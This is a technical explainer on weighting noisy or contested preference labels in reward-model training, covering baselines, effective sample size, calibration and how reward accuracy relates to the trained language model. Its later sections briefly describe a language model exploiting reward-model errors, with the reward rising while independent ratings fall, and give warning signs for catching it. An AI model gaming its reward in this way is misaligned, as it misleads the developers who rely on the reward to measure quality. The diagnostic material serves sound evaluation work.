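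Removing contested pairs doesn't make the reward neutral, because the reward model still has to score long and short answers and will learn to do so from the remaining data. Suppose long answers win 60% of the time on contested pairs and 80% on an equal number of other pairs, where they happen to be more complete, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. With equal weights, it learns a 70/30 preference for long answers. Cutting the contested pairs' weight to 0.2 raises this to 77/23, and dropping them raises it to 80/20. The minority's preference for short answers then has even less effect than before, though nobody chose to reduce it. Dropping the pairs also removes the evidence in the dataset that this minority exists.

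Replacing the dropped votes with an AI judge's labels can hide the disagreement in the same way. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs where the annotators agreed. They also used their classification model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. For 21 of these prompts, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the response that complied every time.

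The reward model therefore has to learn a written policy from training data. If the rule favours one response, annotators can relabel the contested pairs to follow it. If the rule is that length shouldn't matter, the developer can add pairs that differ only in length and label them as ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies such ties in DPO. Each tie pushes the margin m towards zero with a strength of σ(m) − ½, so it has no effect if the model is indifferent and a strong effect if the model has a large, unwanted preference. Training on the ties with the largest margins reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as training on a larger random selection did.

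This overrides all ten annotators, who each cared about length, so the developer should keep the original votes and record the rule that replaced them.

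## Testing whether the weights helped

Weighting can lower the test loss without reducing the effect of bad labels, because weights also change the mix of topics, the size of the updates and the amount of data that training effectively uses. To find out what the weights did, a developer needs baselines that separate these effects, test pairs with several votes each, and a trial that uses the reward model to train a language model.

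### Baselines

| Baseline | What it means if the weighted model does better |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on all pairs | Weighting helps |
| The same weights, shuffled among the pairs | It matters which pairs have the low weights |
| Equal weights on a random subset of the same effective size | The gain doesn't come from using less data |
| Equal weights, with the trusted pairs added to the training data | The trusted labels are worth more as a guide to the weights than as extra examples |

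Every version should start from the same model and get the same amount of tuning. The developer should also rescale the weights to average 1. If they average 0.76, plain gradient descent takes steps about a quarter smaller, and any gain might come only from the smaller steps.

Shuffling the weights across pairs keeps the same set of weights but breaks the link between each weight and its pair. Driss and colleagues used matching random seeds for their weighted and unweighted models, but did not include shuffled weights in their main comparisons. A second shuffle, only among pairs on the same topic, would test whether their gain on STEM pairs came from emphasising technical prompts. If it did, the shuffled weights would work as well as the real ones, because this shuffle preserves each topic's average weight. Shuffling among pairs with similar length differences would test whether the weights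 do more than favour long or short responses.

A small gain in accuracy can be due to chance. Suppose the weighted and unweighted models disagree on 100 of 1,000 test pairs, and the weighted model is right on 60 of them. Its accuracy is 2 points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point. That error reflects only the choice of test pairs, not the variation between training runs, so the developer should also train each version several times with different seeds.

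### Effective sample size

Statisticians also call the effective number of labels, (Σw)² / Σw², the effective sample size. If each label has noise variance v, the weighted average of the labels has variance v·Σw² / (Σw)², while an ordinary average of n labels has variance v/n. Setting these variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. Take 10,000 pairs, of which 3,000 have a weight of 0.2 and the rest a weight of 1. The weights add up to 7,600 and their squares to 7,120, so the effective size is 7,600² / 7,120, or about 8,100. The random-removal baseline should therefore keep about 8,100 pairs. Deleting the 3,000 pairs would leave 7,000, so keeping them at a weight of 0.2 adds the equivalent of about 1,100 pairs.

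The formula assumes that all labels are equally noisy, so 8,100 is the effective sample size if the weights turn out to be uninformative. If the 3,000 downweighted labels have five times the noise variance of the others, equal weights give an estimate only as precise as one from 4,500 good labels. Giving the noisier labels a weight of 0.2 raises that to 7,600.

A smaller sample also limits how far a developer should train a language model against the reward. Aouad and colleagues found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as √(log M) with M comparisons. In their theory, the full limit is √min(log M, K), where K is how far the model may diverge from the reference copy during training. They recommend raising K in step with log M, since a larger K risks exploiting errors in the reward. If effective pairs behaved like real ones, a drop from 10,000 to 8,100 would lower √(log M) by about 1%,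 and a drop to 1,000 would lower it by 13%. This is only a rough guide because Aouad and colleagues didn't test weighted training, but it suggests that mild weights do little harm even when they don't help.

### Why single test labels mislead

Held-out pairs from the same dataset usually contain the same kinds of errors as the training pairs. If 10% of the test labels are flipped at random, a model that ranks a fraction p of the pairs correctly will agree with 0.1 + 0.8p of the labels, so an improvement in true accuracy from 80% to 85% is measured as one from 74% to 78%. The measured gain is smaller, but the better model still scores higher.

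Errors that annotators share can make the worse reward model score higher on a test. Suppose the labels favour a long, false answer in 10% of the test pairs, and two reward models each rank 80% of the other pairs correctly. If one model always repeats the annotators' mistake and the other never does, the first scores 82% and the second 72%, although their true accuracies are 72% and 82%. A developer who relied on this test would reject weights that had removed the bias.

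Accuracy also ignores the size of the margin. Suppose 700 of 1,000 test pairs are clear-cut, with 90% of people preferring the same response, and the other 300 are exact ties. Weighting raises the share of clear-cut pairs that the model ranks correctly from 92% to 95%, but it also raises the model's probability for its favoured response on ties from 55% to 90%. Agreement with single labels rises from 73.5% to 75.2%, with no loss from the ties, because any prediction about a tie is right half the time. The average loss on the ties rises from 0.70 to 1.20. With a penalty β of 0.5, a language model that was initially equally likely to give either of two tied responses would now give the favoured one 99% of the time instead of 60%.

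### Separate results for each type of pair

The test set should contain several hundred pairs with at least five new votes each, which the developer sorts into agreed, near-tie and contested pairs in the same way as in the audit. Experts should correct any agreed pairs on which the majority made a factual mistake. An invented set of results shows what to report:

| Test pairs | Measure | Target | Equal weights | Real weights | Shuffled weights |
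|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 agreed | Ranked correctly | 100% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| 600 agreed | Probability given to the majority's choice | 92% | 86% | 92% | 85% |
| 250 near-ties | Probability given to the model's favoured response | 50% | 58% | 71% | 58% |
| 150 contested | Probability given to the majority's choice | 60% | 62% | 74% | 61% |

The real weights improved the ranking of agreed pairs and the shuffled weights didn't, so the improvement depended on which pairs had low weights. But the real weights also made the model overstate preferences on near-ties and contested pairs. Dividing every margin by 2.6 would lower the predicted probabilities for those two groups to roughly 59% and 60%, but it would also lower the one for agreed pairs from 92% to about 72%. The developer needs different weights because no single rescaling corrects all three.

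Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so the developer should also check calibration across the range of predictions. Among pairs where the model gives its favoured response a probability of about 75%, about 75% of the votes should go to that response. With few votes per pair, even perfect predictions show some error. For example, the vote share from five votes on an evenly divided pair has a variance of 0.05, so a prediction of 50% has an average squared error of 0.05. Comparing two models on the same votes avoids this problem.

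If the developer knows each annotator's group, the report should include the average probability the model gives to each group's choices. In the earlier example, weighting turns the 60/40 preference for long necklace answers into 75/25. The model's accuracy on these pairs stays at 60%, but the probability it gives to the minority's choices falls from 40% to 25%, and only the figures by group would show this.

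The "Ties" questions in *RewardBench 2* (2025) are a useful example of how to test near-ties. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A reward model scores well if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model with a higher overall score can score lower on Ties. The top-ranked model scored 84.1 overall and 81.2 on Ties, while the third-ranked model scored 80.5 and 90.6. A developer can write similar questions for other subjects, such as a request for one suitable gift.

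### Added flips and natural disagreement

Most published tests of noise correction flip some labels in a dataset and treat the original labels as correct. The main results for ROPO, collaborative reward modeling, SelectiveRM, RW-DPO and CleanRM rely on these added flips. They make it easy to count how many flips a method finds, but they differ from the noise most developers have. Many random flips land on clear-cut pairs, where they contradict an obvious pattern, while natural disagreement often involves no error.

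A correction's advantage can nearly disappear when no labels are deliberately flipped. Xu and colleagues tested theirs on HH Golden, a dataset in which preferred and rejected responses come from clearly different sources. With 40% of the labels flipped, their method ranked 98.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 62.0% for the best competing method. With no added flips, the figures were 99.6% and 99.2%, and the lead in win rate shrank from 24.5 points to 0.35. On UltraFeedback, they removed pairs with similar scores from the test set even when they trained on the full data, so those results provide little evidence about near-ties.

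Flipping labels in a pattern is more realistic than flipping them at random. In Li and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, patterned flips hurt RIME more than random flips did in 83% of comparisons at a 10% flip rate. But researchers still have to choose the pattern, and a method may do well only because its assumptions match that choice. Pan and colleagues also corrupted the validation labels and tuned the competing methods on them. This gives a fairer picture of what a method can achieve in practice, because developers with noisy data seldom have clean labels for tuning.

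If a dataset has several annotators per pair, the developer can test the weights on natural noise. The developer trains on one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair and evaluates the model on other pairs, using all the annotators' votes. The training labels then include noise from accidental clicks, near-ties and differences of taste in their usual proportions. Repeating the training with new random choices shows how much the results depend on which labels were chosen. The developer still needs some expert labels to catch errors that annotators share. If the weights help only after the developer deliberately flips some labels, equal weights are the better choice for the original data.

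### From reward accuracy to a better language model

A reward model that passes these tests may still train a worse language model. The trial that takes the least compute is to have the reward model pick the best of N responses from an existing language model. Only the order of the scores affects the pick, so weights can't improve the result just by making the rewards larger. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of their picks from 16 responses.

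Accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well. When the same project trained language models against 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model they were training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) paired 13 reward models with four small language models. It used a separate reward model as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on a general benchmark predicted the gain even less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

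Their theory offers an explanation. In a simple case, training changes a response's score inside the language model at a rate of

(probability of the response) × (its reward − the current average reward)

A reward model's error on a response that the language model almost never writes has little effect on training. Giving a poor response the wrong reward usually doesn't matter either, as long as that reward stays below average. Scoring a common but mediocre response too low can even help, because training might otherwise settle on it before finding a better one. Accuracy counts all these errors equally, so the test pairs should include responses from the language model that the developer plans to train.

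Benchmarks closer to the intended use better predict how well the trained language model performs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models and found that accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained language models' performance, while accuracy on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that benchmark accuracy is more closely linked to the trained model's quality when the benchmark measures individual users' preferences.

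A reward model can also choose the right response for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts in writing. Training one only to give the correct verdict raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with faulty explanations rose from 40% to 47%. Across the models, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with results after reinforcement learning. A score that also required a sound explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, though some of the models had trained on a similar score. An ordinary reward model gives no explanation, but the padding test from the audit still works on its scores.

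Accuracy may be a better guide when comparing a weighted reward model with an unweighted one, because the two usually share a base model and most of their data. Pan and colleagues trained two language models against each of six versions of a reward model and tested the results on three safety benchmarks. For both language models, the ranking on every benchmark matched the ranking of the reward models by accuracy on clean labels.

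But even among closely related reward models, the more accurate one can produce a worse language model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two stories, then used their choices to train language models with DPO. Some judges gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first. The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but their choices produced worse language models in seven of eight comparisons. For one judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better language model than a later version with 82.3%.

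### Judging the trained language model

The language models in this comparison should differ only in the reward model used to train them. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, uses the same prompts, starting model, settings and number of generated responses in every run, and its evaluators are unconnected to the reward models. The developer should also compare the language models at the same divergence from the reference copy, or try several values of the penalty β for each. Otherwise, a reward model could appear better only because it gives larger rewards.

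The best judges are people who don't know which model wrote each response. If the weights affect contested pairs, the judges should include people from every group with a stake in the outcome. A reward model trained on other data can judge more responses, but it may share the tested model's biases. Raychev and colleagues used a large judge that, like the winning judges in their study, gave verdicts without reasoning. When they had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the apparent winner in only 42.

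The developer should track the reward and the independent judge's score throughout training to catch errors that the language model exploits. If the reward keeps rising while the judge's score falls, the language model has probably learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared rewards with actual correctness on questions with known answers. Across 25,600 responses from training, the average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers, and the gap between them didn't widen. Questions of taste have no answer key, so people need to rate a fresh sample of responses at regular intervals.

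Simple counts can also help. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* project, responses kept getting longer under a reward model with 7 billion parameters, but their length was much more stable under one with 72 billion. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line, which rating one story at a time would easily miss.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
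|---|---|---|
| Shuffled weights work as well as the real ones | The gain comes from gentler training or less data | Return to equal weights and tune the learning rate |
| Margins keep growing while test accuracy stays flat | The model is memorising labels, or repeated reweighting is exaggerating majorities | Stop earlier, penalise large parameters, or stop updating the weights |
| Weights track response length | The trusted set or scoring model favours one length | Balance the trusted set by length and learn the weights again |
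| Low weights fall mostly on one group of annotators | The method is treating a minority preference as noise | Restore full weight to contested pairs and judge reliability only on questions the guidelines settle |
| Accuracy rises on agreed pairs, but predictions on near-ties become extreme | Near-ties have too little influence | Raise their weights, or train on ties and vote shares |
| Loss falls on the trusted set but rises on the test set | There are too many weights for the number of trusted pairs | Learn one weight per group or data source |
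| Effective sample size falls below about half the number of pairs | A few pairs dominate training | Cap the largest weights |
| The method helps only with added flips | The simulated errors differ from the real ones | Keep equal weights and relabel suspicious pairs |
| The reward rises while independent ratings fall | The language model is exploiting errors in the reward | Stop earlier, then collect labels on its new responses and retrain the reward model |
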